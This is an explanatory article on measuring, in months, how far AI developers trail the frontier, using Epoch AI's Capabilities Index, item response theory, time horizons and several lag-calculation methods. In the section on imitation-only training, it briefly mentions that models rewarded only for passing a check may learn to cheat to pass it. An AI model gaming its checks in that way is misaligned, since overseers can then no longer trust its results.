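# Measuring in months how far an AI developer trails the frontier

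## What "months behind the frontier" means

People who follow artificial intelligence often describe the gap between two developers as a length of time, saying that one company's best model is "four months behind" another's, or that a whole country is "a year behind". These figures are estimates based on test scores, and two careful people can get different numbers of months for the same models.

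The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them, so that testers can compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Since a single benchmark covers so little, the research organisation Epoch AI also fits scores from many benchmarks onto one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150.

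The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Edwards and Emberson (2026) point out in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so comparing released models probably understates their lead.

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. Meta's Llama models and the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot are open-weight. Many people call such models "open source", but a stricter definition also requires publishing the training data and code. TIME noted in 2024 that Meta does not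 publish these for Llama.

### Two distances on one chart

On a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, the frontier is a staircase that rises whenever a new model beats every earlier one and never goes down. A weaker model is a dot below the stairs. Its lag, in months, is the horizontal distance from the dot back to the day the staircase first reached the dot's height. This differs from the score gap, which is the vertical distance, in points, from the dot up to the staircase.

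The Chinese developer Z.ai released a model named GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from the following month it stands at 149.94. The best-scoring model already on the market that day was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.73, so the score gap was just under 8 points. GPT-5 had reached 150.00 on 7 August 2025, which makes the lag eight months. The two eights agree only because the frontier was gaining roughly one ECI point a month over that stretch. Had it been gaining two, the same 8 points would have come to about four months. (The average that Edwards and Emberson give for early 2026 is shorter, at four months, partly because they count a statistical tie as having caught up.)

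A model that is four months behind the frontier can do today roughly what the best model could do four months ago. This lag does not show whether its developer will reach today's frontier four months from now, which is harder to determine. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, matched recent open-weight models with closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI added that this result does not predict whether later open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

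### Why people prefer months to points

Points have no meaning outside the test that produced them. In an analysis last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o1 with Phi-4, then the best model that anyone could download. Phi-4 was 20 percentage points behind on GPQA Diamond and 29 behind on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems. A layman can't tell from either number whether the difference is large. A combined scale removes the disagreement between tests, but its points are just as hard for a layman to interpret. When Edwards and Emberson reported an average gap of 8 ECI points, they had to add that this is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which helps only readers who have used both.

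A lag in months, by contrast, can be compared with other things measured in months, such as release cycles. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with three numbered versions in between, so at that pace a developer four months behind is about three releases behind. A customer can also treat the lag as a waiting time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does this when it says that closed models handle tasks that take a person eight to twelve hours and that open models get there about four months later. That is a forecast as well as a measurement, and it will be right only if the lag stays the same.

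The lag interests governments because it indicates how long they have to prepare for new capabilities to spread. If a closed model becomes good at breaking into computer networks, its developer can monitor users and ban some of them, but nobody can do that once an open-weight model has the same skill. The lag therefore approximates how long defenders have to repair their systems, which AISI gives as one reason for measuring it. In a 2024 report quoted by TIME, Epoch's researchers similarly called the lag "a window for policymakers and AI labs" to study new capabilities before they spread.

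A drawback of measuring in months is that the frontier doesn't advance by the same amount every month. When it moves faster, a developer can fall further behind in capability while its lag in months stays the same.

### The usual case: open-weight against closed models

Most published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones. One reason is that outsiders can run open-weight models on their own machines indefinitely, without the developer's permission. The stronger reason is that publishing weights is irreversible. Users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies, so the date a capability becomes downloadable matters even to people who don't otherwise follow model rankings. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap keeps widening, regulators can concentrate on closed models, where new capabilities will appear first. If it narrows, they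 have to think much harder about whether and when to regulate open development, which has no central party to regulate. Lags can also be measured between other groups, such as countries. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a range of four to 14 months.

In 2024, Epoch made an early estimate of how far open models lagged behind closed ones. According to TIME, its researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018, looking at their benchmark results and training compute. They concluded that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. Their leading example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after OpenAI released it.

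The same Llama model looks much closer to the frontier in the ECI data that Epoch AI published in October 2025. It scores 129.73 there, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model when Llama came out and was barely a month old. Both 16 months and one month are defensible figures for Llama's lag, because they measure different things. Sixteen months is the time between GPT-4 and this open model that could equal it. But Llama scored well above GPT-4 on the ECI, and the frontier had reached Llama's level only in June 2024. By the definition of lag given above, one month is the right figure, though people remembered the 16-month figure.

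Estimates of the gap become less precise as they are repeated. Epoch AI had used the ECI to calculate that closed models led by an average of 3.5 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the lead as "less than one year" in the text and "approximately one year" in the caption to a chart of ECI scores. More recent estimates range from about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) to six or seven months for cyberattack skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

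### Two ways to train a model

Months can also measure how far a developer would fall behind if it chose to train without one of the methods its rivals rely on. Here, that method is outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the alternative is imitation.

In imitative training, the developer gives the model a page on which someone has already worked out 17 × 24: 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408. The model reads the page a piece at a time and predicts each next piece. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable. The model learns to write pages like that one, including any mistakes in it.

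In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model gets a question without a worked solution, such as a multiplication problem whose answer is 408, and writes, say, sixteen attempts. A program checks only the final answer of each attempt. Only attempts that end in 408 earn a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like those more probable. The model learns whatever working tends to end in the right answer, including working that no person would have thought to write down. For computer code, the check is usually whether the program passes its tests.

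Developers normally use both imitation and reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a sequence in which a developer first pre-trains a model to imitate billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. The developer then refines the model, partly with selected examples (more imitation) and partly with reinforcement learning. Heavy use of outcome-based rewards has produced reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and do especially well in mathematics and programming. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Because no leading developer does without the method, it is hard to tell how much it contributes. The lag of open-weight models doesn't show this either, since their developers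 also use it.

Two other techniques fall between learning by imitation and learning from outcomes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the model earns a reward for the kind they prefer. The reward depends on the raters' judgement rather than on a check of correctness, and a rater may prefer a clear and courteous answer without having worked out whether it is correct. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to copy the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student only imitates, but the working it copies may exist only because the teacher's developer rewarded correct results. Some researchers have distilled models using as few as 1,000 examples from leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

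### Three versions of the commitment

A developer might give up outcome-based reinforcement learning for safety, since a model rewarded only for passing a check may learn to pass it by cheating. But a promise to "train by imitation" could mean at least three things, which would set the developer back by different amounts.

- (a) No reinforcement learning at all. The developer pre-trains on existing text and refines the model on demonstrations that people wrote. It does not reward human preferences either, and it keeps the outputs of reasoning models out of its data. That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because such models have by now written a good deal of the text on the web. The developer would need either a filter or an early cut-off date.

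- (b) Human preferences, but no checked outcomes. The developer may reward answers that people like. It may not reward a model because its answer matched a key or its code passed a test. The boundary is a little soft: a rater who works through the sum before choosing between two answers is checking an outcome by hand. To keep (b) from sliding into the thing it forbids, the developer would have to set rules for what raters may check.

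- (c) Imitation only, with other developers' reasoning models among the things imitated. The developer never runs reinforcement learning itself, but it may train on long working that a rival's reasoning model has written.

Version (c) gives up much less than (a), but unlike the other two, it depends on other developers. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. A developer under (c) can follow closely only while another developer keeps using the renounced method and its outputs remain accessible. If every developer adopted (c) at once, nobody would produce new teachers. The lag under (c) is therefore measured against rivals who have not renounced the method.

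How can we measure a lag in months when people can dispute both the scores and the rule for "caught up"? How many months behind would each of these commitments put a developer that otherwise had the money, chips and staff of a frontier company?

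## Putting models from different years on one scale

Measuring a lag in months requires scores on one scale for models from several different years. A single good benchmark can provide that scale over a few months but not over several years, because it separates models only within a narrow band of ability. As Epoch AI points out, very weak models all score 0% and very good ones all score 100%, even when some are far better than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

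Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. A test hard enough to separate 2026 models will therefore put most 2023 models near zero, and a test that suited 2023 models is now too easy. Two models from different years often have no benchmark in common, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

School examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. Their solution is item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils at the same time. Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a close relative of it to AI benchmarks. Their model is one line long:

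score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here m stands for an AI model and b for a benchmark. The other symbols are:

- C_m, the capability of the model, which is a single number.
- D_b, the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b, the slope of the benchmark, which sets how fast scores rise as capability rises.
- σ, the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

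The sigmoid gives 50% at x = 0, 73% at x = 1, 88% at x = 2 and 27% at x = −1, and it flattens towards both ends. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50% on it. A more capable model should score higher, but each further step in capability adds less as the score nears 100%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a gentle slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model at ECI 140 to 59% for one at 150. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test separates similar models better but is useful for a shorter time.

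Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself, including GPQA Diamond, and had collected the other scores from outside sources. The team excluded models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. It also left release dates and training compute out of the fit, so the steady rise in estimated capabilities over the years comes from the scores, not from an assumption that models improve over time.

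The unknowns are one capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all. A computer program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. For each filled cell of the grid, it squares the difference between the score the formula predicts and the real score. It then adjusts the 255 numbers to make the sum of these squares as small as possible, which is ordinary least squares. The program also adds a small penalty for large values, a technique called regularization. Without a penalty of this kind, a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have no finite best estimate, since a higher capability would always fit slightly better. The calculation takes a few seconds.

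The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences C − D unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. (Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero and their unit.) Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The estimates changed very little when they used other benchmarks instead.

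### An example by hand

Suppose an old model, A, has taken only an easy test, and a new model, Z, has taken only a hard one. A third model, B, has taken both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and set the easy test's difficulty to 0.

1. A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty: C = 0.
2. B scores 88% on the easy test. Since σ(2) is 88%, B's capability is 2.
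3. B scores 27% on the hard test. Since σ(−1) is 27%, the hard test lies one unit above B, and its difficulty is 3.
4. Z scores 73% on the hard test. Since σ(1) is 73%, Z lies one unit above the test, and its capability is 4.

Z is four units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. By the same formula, A would have scored about 5% on the hard test and Z about 98% on the easy one, so neither test alone could have measured the distance well.

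The answer depends on the slopes, though. If the hard test's slope were 2 instead of 1, B would lie only half a unit below that test and Z only half a unit above it, so Z's capability would be 3. Determining the slope takes several linking models, each with scores on both tests, which is why Ho and colleagues required a minimum number of benchmarks for each model.

Errors also travel along the chain. If a tester finds a marking mistake in the easy test and corrects B's score from 88% to 92%, B's capability rises to 2.44, the hard test's difficulty to 3.44 and Z's capability to 4.44. Z gains almost half a unit without being retested. In the real data many links overlap, so a single correction changes the estimates much less, but it spreads in the same way.

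### From raw units to ECI points

The raw estimates are awkward to use. Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 and concede that this number means little on its own. Epoch AI gets the ECI by rescaling and shifting the raw estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The paper's table gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a raw capability of 1.81. The 0.84 raw units between the two models therefore correspond to 20 ECI points, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. The first GPT-4, at 1.60, scores about 125 on the ECI, and the frontier's yearly growth in the paper, 0.55 units, equals about 13 points.

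In its guide to the index, Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that a given number of points always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark (the score divided by the gap between it and 100%) by the same factor. On WeirdML, a ten-point gain slightly more than doubles the odds anywhere on the scale.

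Even this depends on the choice of a sigmoid. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. Equal steps on the scale also don't always match what users notice. In a version of the fit that included older models, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1 unit above GPT-4, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. The team suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that jump feel smaller, and that the sparse early data may make GPT-3's score unreliable.

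The size of the score gaps between models hardly matters for a lag measured in months. Dating a model requires only its place in the order of frontier models, above one and below the next. Stretching the top half of the scale to twice its length would double every score gap there but leave every lag unchanged.

Epoch AI has changed how it fits the index since the paper. The formula is the same, but according to Epoch AI the calculation is now Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of one best value. The published ECI is the average of that range and comes with a 90% interval. A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores at the extremes carry little information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI fixes their ECI scores by definition, and every other model's interval describes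 its position relative to those two. The index currently draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

### Translating points into hours of work

An ECI score does not indicate which tasks a model can do. To partly address this, Ho and colleagues linked their scale to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates time horizons from software tasks.

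Ho and colleagues took the models in METR's data and chose about 60% of them at random. For these they fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and they used the remaining models to check it. They report an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The line is:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

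The result is a time horizon of about eight minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about three hours for GPT-5. The time horizon doubles with every 0.19 raw units, or between four and five ECI points. This agrees with the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's guide that five points were worth about one doubling when the index came out.

Single benchmarks mostly predict time horizons less well. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, and the median was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that had enough models in common with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high R² can easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, did worse than guessing the average, which is odd because METR's tasks are also about software. These results are decent evidence that pooling benchmarks captures something that a single test misses.

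Time horizons and ECI scores are correlated but not interchangeable. With an R² of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, a model's real horizon can be half or twice the one predicted from its ECI score. A factor of two is four or five ECI points, or about four months at the frontier's recent pace. Measuring one developer in time horizons and another in ECI points, then converting, could therefore create or erase a typical lag.

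### Other scales

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two general indexes with similar purposes. The better known is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 5.0.1, combines nine tests, with a quarter of the weight each on knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. People choose these weights, whereas in the ECI each benchmark's influence is determined by its fitted difficulty and slope.

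An average like this is easy to understand, but its meaning changes whenever the tests change, which is often. All nine of the Intelligence Index's current tests were added in January 2026 or later. The index dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, in October. New tests are usually harder than the ones they replace, so scores fall. A newsletter writer, datamager, noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the best model had gone from GPT-5 to the much stronger GPT-5.6. The index can therefore be used to measure a lag only if the trailing model and the older frontier models all have scores under the same version, and even then the older models may be too weak for the new tests.

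The second index, the Progress Index, avoids this. Like the ECI, it is an item response theory estimate, and Artificial Analysis describes it as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so models released years apart can be compared. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses it to chart open-weight models against closed ones, and countries against each other, over time. Each model appears with its highest score across effort settings, which control how long it works before answering.

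The Progress Index differs from the ECI mainly in its data. It uses Artificial Analysis's own evaluations, which the company says it runs under identical conditions for all models. The ECI combines Epoch AI's own runs with leaderboard results and scores that developers report for their own models. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may report only flattering results, but says that its own runs and the independent leaderboards reduce the problem. The ECI also covers a wider range of tests. Where the two indexes give similar lags, the result probably doesn't depend on how one organization tests models.

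A third option is to skip the composite scales and compare time horizons directly. Hours of work are an easy unit to understand, and the scale has no arbitrary zero. But measuring how long skilled people take to do each task is slow and expensive. As a result, far fewer models have time horizons than have benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that 20 of their 38 benchmarks had fewer than five models in common with METR's data. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a lag in time horizons is mainly a lag in software work.

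### What a single number hides

The formula gives each model a single capability number, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. Ho and colleagues know this is false and checked how much it matters. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions reached an average R² of 0.81, so the single number explained most of the variation in scores. The errors follow a pattern, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where a model has to work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models scored below the prediction and Gemini models scored above it. The team calls this weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into code and Google DeepMind into images.

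Greg Burnham, whose analysis the paper cites, looked for a second number that would account for most of what the first leaves unexplained. He named it "Claudiness", and it is high for models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A developer with an unusual profile therefore has several lags. If it were level with the frontier on code and a year behind on images, its ECI lag would fall somewhere in between and wouldn't describe either ability. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score even if it is very capable in its own field.

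Using benchmark averages also loses detail. True item response theory uses each test-taker's result on each question. Ho and colleagues had only each model's overall percentage for many benchmarks, so the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, enter the fit as one figure per model. Two models that score 60% look identical even if they got different questions right, and nobody can use the fit to find faulty questions. The weighting also becomes a little arbitrary, because splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much without changing any answers. The team accepted these drawbacks because question-level results do not exist for many benchmarks, and leaving those out would have narrowed the range of tests.

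### Why old scores keep moving

Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new data can change the score of a model that nobody has retested, as happened to model Z above. The size of the changes is visible in tables that Epoch AI published at three different times:

| Model | October 2025 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 140.56 | 142.83 | 142.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 139.63 | 142.19 | 141.97 |
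| o3 | 144.16 | 147.27 | 147.06 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | 150.00 | 150.00 |

Between October and May, o3 gained 3.1 points and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gained 2.6. The distance from o3 to GPT-5 shrank from almost 6 points to less than 3. In October, Epoch AI had used that distance to illustrate the size of the average gap between open-weight and closed models.

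Refitting is one cause of the later rise, and the handling of effort settings is another. The October table scores each setting separately (the figures above for o1 and o3 are for high effort), while Epoch AI's May table gives each model one score for all its settings together. In October, GPT-5 scored 150.00 at medium effort but only 148.45 at high effort. Working longer should not make a model less capable, so the difference of 1.55 points is probably noise, perhaps because the two settings had scores on different sets of benchmarks. If Epoch AI had fixed the high-effort score at 150 instead, o3 would have scored about 145.4 in October and DeepSeek-R1 about 140.4. That choice alone could account for around a third of the rise.

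These changes affect some lags more than others. DeepSeek-R1 remains slightly below o1 in all three tables because both models' scores rose together. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so DeepSeek-R1's lag on its release day was a little over five months in each table.

In the May figures, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5, which put it eight months behind the frontier on its release day. In Epoch AI's September table it scores 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, the next model after GPT-5 to set a record. The frontier first reached that level on 18 November 2025 with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, so GLM-5.1's lag drops to less than five months. The list of record-setting models also changed. In the May figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro set a record when it came out in February 2026. In September its score was two points lower and below that of GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI had released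 two weeks before it, so it no longer counted as a record.

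## Calculating the lag in months

Once models from different years have scores on one scale, there are at least four ways to calculate a lag, and their results for the same model can differ by months. For example, Epoch AI's table of May 2026 gives an ECI score of 151.60 to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. Its lag on release day is between five and seven and a half months, depending on the method.

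The same table shows which models had raised the frontier in the preceding year, and which one raised it three days later:

| Release date | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.13 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 |
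| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 |

### Looking up the date

The simplest procedure takes three steps:

1. Note the trailing model's score and release date.
2. Go through the frontier models in order of release and stop at the first one that scores at least as high.
3. Count the time between the two release dates.

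yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as gap = D − T, where D is the day the trailing model came out and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached its score. On the Intelligence Index in June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, but that number plays no part in the calculation.

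For Kimi K2.6, the search stops at Gemini 3 Pro. The gap from 18 November to 20 April is 153 days, or five months. This procedure follows the definition of lag most directly of the four.

This method gives a coarse result because the frontier rises in steps. Kimi K2.6 would have had the same lag with any score from 150.22 to 153.45. GLM-5.1 came out 13 days earlier and scored only 1.66 points lower, but its lag is eight months because it fell just short of GPT-5's 150.00. The difference between the two lags greatly overstates the difference between the models.

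A stricter analyst might count from the last record that the model beat. For Kimi K2.6 this is GPT-5 Pro's, set 195 days (6.4 months) earlier. A compromise is to interpolate by drawing a straight line between the two neighbouring records and finding when it reaches Kimi's score of 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro scored 3.24 points more than GPT-5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6 scored 1.39 points more than GPT-5 Pro, which is 43% of that gap. The two records are 42 days apart, so the line reaches Kimi's score 18 days after GPT-5 Pro's record of 7 October, giving a lag of 5.8 months.

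Both of these variants are easy to get wrong because an analyst can overlook GPT-5 Pro, which attracted much less attention than GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5 instead gives 8.4 months, or 6.8 with interpolation. GPT-5 Pro leads GPT-5 by only 0.21 points, far too little to be meaningful, but including it shortens the first figure by two months and the second by one. The plain look-up gives five months with or without GPT-5 Pro, which is a good reason to prefer it. Interpolation makes some sense for estimating when the leading developers themselves had a capability, since they presumably didn't jump from 150 to 153 overnight, but outsiders don't know whether progress inside those companies followed a straight line.

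The look-up can also be used to compare developers of closed models. Robin Haselhorst used it with ECI scores to compare open models with closed ones, and then OpenAI with Anthropic. The second comparison measured how many months before or after Anthropic each OpenAI model reached its score. When two developers are close, the lag can switch between positive and negative from one release to the next.

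### Counting every threshold

The look-up considers only the highest level that a model reaches. An alternative is to measure a gap for every level that the model was the first of its group to reach:

1. Choose a set of thresholds, such as every whole ECI point, or every five percentage points on a single benchmark.
2. For each threshold, find the first frontier model and the first model of the trailing group to cross it.
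3. Treat the time between the two as one observation, and average the observations.

The previous open-weight record was Kimi K2.5's 148.22, so Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model to cross the thresholds at 149, 150 and 151. GPT-5 had crossed the lower two 8.4 months earlier and Gemini 3 Pro had crossed 151 five months earlier, so the average lag is 7.3 months. As the thresholds get closer together, the average approaches 6.9 months.

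This is longer than the look-up's five months because it measures how long closed models were the only ones to have reached each of these levels. The result also depends on which models are in the trailing group. Epoch AI's table has no licence entry for GLM-5.1. If it counts as an open-weight model, it had already crossed every threshold up to 149.94 before Kimi K2.6, which closed only the newer gaps. The average with fine thresholds would then drop to 5.3 months.

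The big advantage of thresholds is that they need no common scale, so an analyst can pool gaps from a dozen separate benchmarks because all the gaps are in months. But few benchmarks have tested every important model. If testers skipped the closed model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured gap starts too late and is too short, while skipping the first open-weight model to cross makes it too long. Somebody has to judge, for each threshold, whether the models that appear to have crossed it first really did.

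### Dividing the score gap by the pace

A lag can also come from the vertical distance on the chart:

1. Subtract the trailing model's score from the frontier's score on the same day.
2. Estimate the pace of the frontier in points per year.
3. Divide the gap by the pace, and multiply by 12 to get months.

On 20 April the frontier model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 6.13 ECI points above Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. So the lag is 6.13 / 14 × 12, or 5.3 months, which agrees well with the look-up.

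The two methods agreed for three days. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the score gap to 7.75 points, and the same division now gave 6.6 months. Under the look-up method, Kimi's lag had grown by only three days. Both answers are valid, but they differ because the division depends on the frontier's latest release, while the look-up leaves out everything that happened after the frontier passed the trailing model's level.

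The division also assumes that the pace was steady. If the frontier has recently sped up, a two-year average understates the current pace and overstates the lag. But the method doesn't require a frontier model near the trailing model's level. It works even for a model that nobody has built, if someone can estimate how many points it would trail by, so it is useful for judging a training method that no leading developer has stopped using.

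### Converting time horizons

The last procedure uses time horizons. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve of the model's success rate passes 50%. Frontier horizons have grown roughly exponentially, which means that they double at regular intervals. A model that is one doubling time behind therefore has half the frontier's horizon, and a model two doubling times behind has a quarter. In general:

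ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Here the ratio is the frontier's horizon divided by the trailing model's. Mozilla fitted a lag of about 4.4 months to METR's data and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. Dividing one by the other gives 0.8 doublings, and 2^0.8 is 1.74, so closed models manage tasks about 1.74 times as long. To go from a ratio to a lag, one turns the formula round:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

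With a ratio of 1.74, this calculation gives a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla calculated the ratio by converting that lag into task lengths, so the ratio adds no evidence for the lag.

The formula can't be applied directly to Kimi K2.6 because METR's list of updates up to May 2026 doesn't include it. The last open-weight model on the list is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. However, we can estimate the lag using the line that Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and time horizon. It predicts a time horizon of just under four hours for Kimi K2.6 and ten hours for GPT-5.4 Pro. The ratio is 2.6, or 1.37 doublings, which at 5.5 months per doubling gives a lag of 7.5 months.

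The 7.5 months is about two months more than the 5.3 months from dividing by the pace. Both calculations start from the same 6.13 points, but they use different speeds. On the line from Ho and colleagues, one doubling of the time horizon is worth about 4.5 ECI points. A frontier that gains 14 points a year covers those in 3.8 months, whereas the time horizon of Mozilla's closed models takes 5.5 months to double. Combining the line with Mozilla's doubling time carries this disagreement into the lag, so the 7.5 months is the least reliable of these figures. The line also fits individual models only loosely. It predicts a time horizon of three hours for GPT-5, but METR measured about 2 hours 17 minutes. An error of that size in only one of the two models would shift the lag by about two months.

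The procedure is more reliable when both models have been measured directly, but METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mozilla already puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours.

### Epoch AI's two studies

The frontier advances in steps, and a single model's lag depends a good deal on where those steps fall, so the best-known figures are averages. Two of them come from Epoch AI, and their methods differ more than a reader would guess from the headlines.

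Luke Emberson's October 2025 study for Epoch AI covers January 2023 to October 2025. It draws one staircase for the overall frontier and another for open-weight models, then averages the horizontal distance between them over every ECI score that both lines cover. This amounts to the threshold procedure with infinitely fine thresholds. The lag comes out at 3.5 months on average, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3. The vertical distance, averaged over dates, is 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

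Scores are noisy, so Emberson counted an open-weight model as having caught up if its score was not significantly below the older frontier model's. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 against GPT-4's 126, so it counted as having caught up after about 14 months. If the rule had required a higher score, GPT-4's lead would have lasted 16 months, until Llama 3.1 405B.

The study warned that the gap at the end of the study period probably looked too large, because newer open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not yet have enough benchmark results for an ECI score. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had a score, but it was slightly below that of DeepSeek-R1, the model it was expected to overtake. The study's gap was still too large, because Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B Thinking, available since July 2025, scored more than three points above DeepSeek-R1.

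In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI published a new estimate for 1 January to 28 May of that year. They averaged over days instead of scores, and they made the rule for ties explicit with a technique called the bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data that went into it:

1. Draw benchmark scores at random from the full set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some scores appear several times in the sample and others not at all.
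2. Refit the ECI to this sample, which gives every model a slightly different score.
3. Repeat many times. Within each sample, compare the open-weight model with each earlier frontier model.
4. Count the open-weight model as level with a frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.
5. For each day, take the best open-weight model available and find the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better than it. The time since then is that day's lag.

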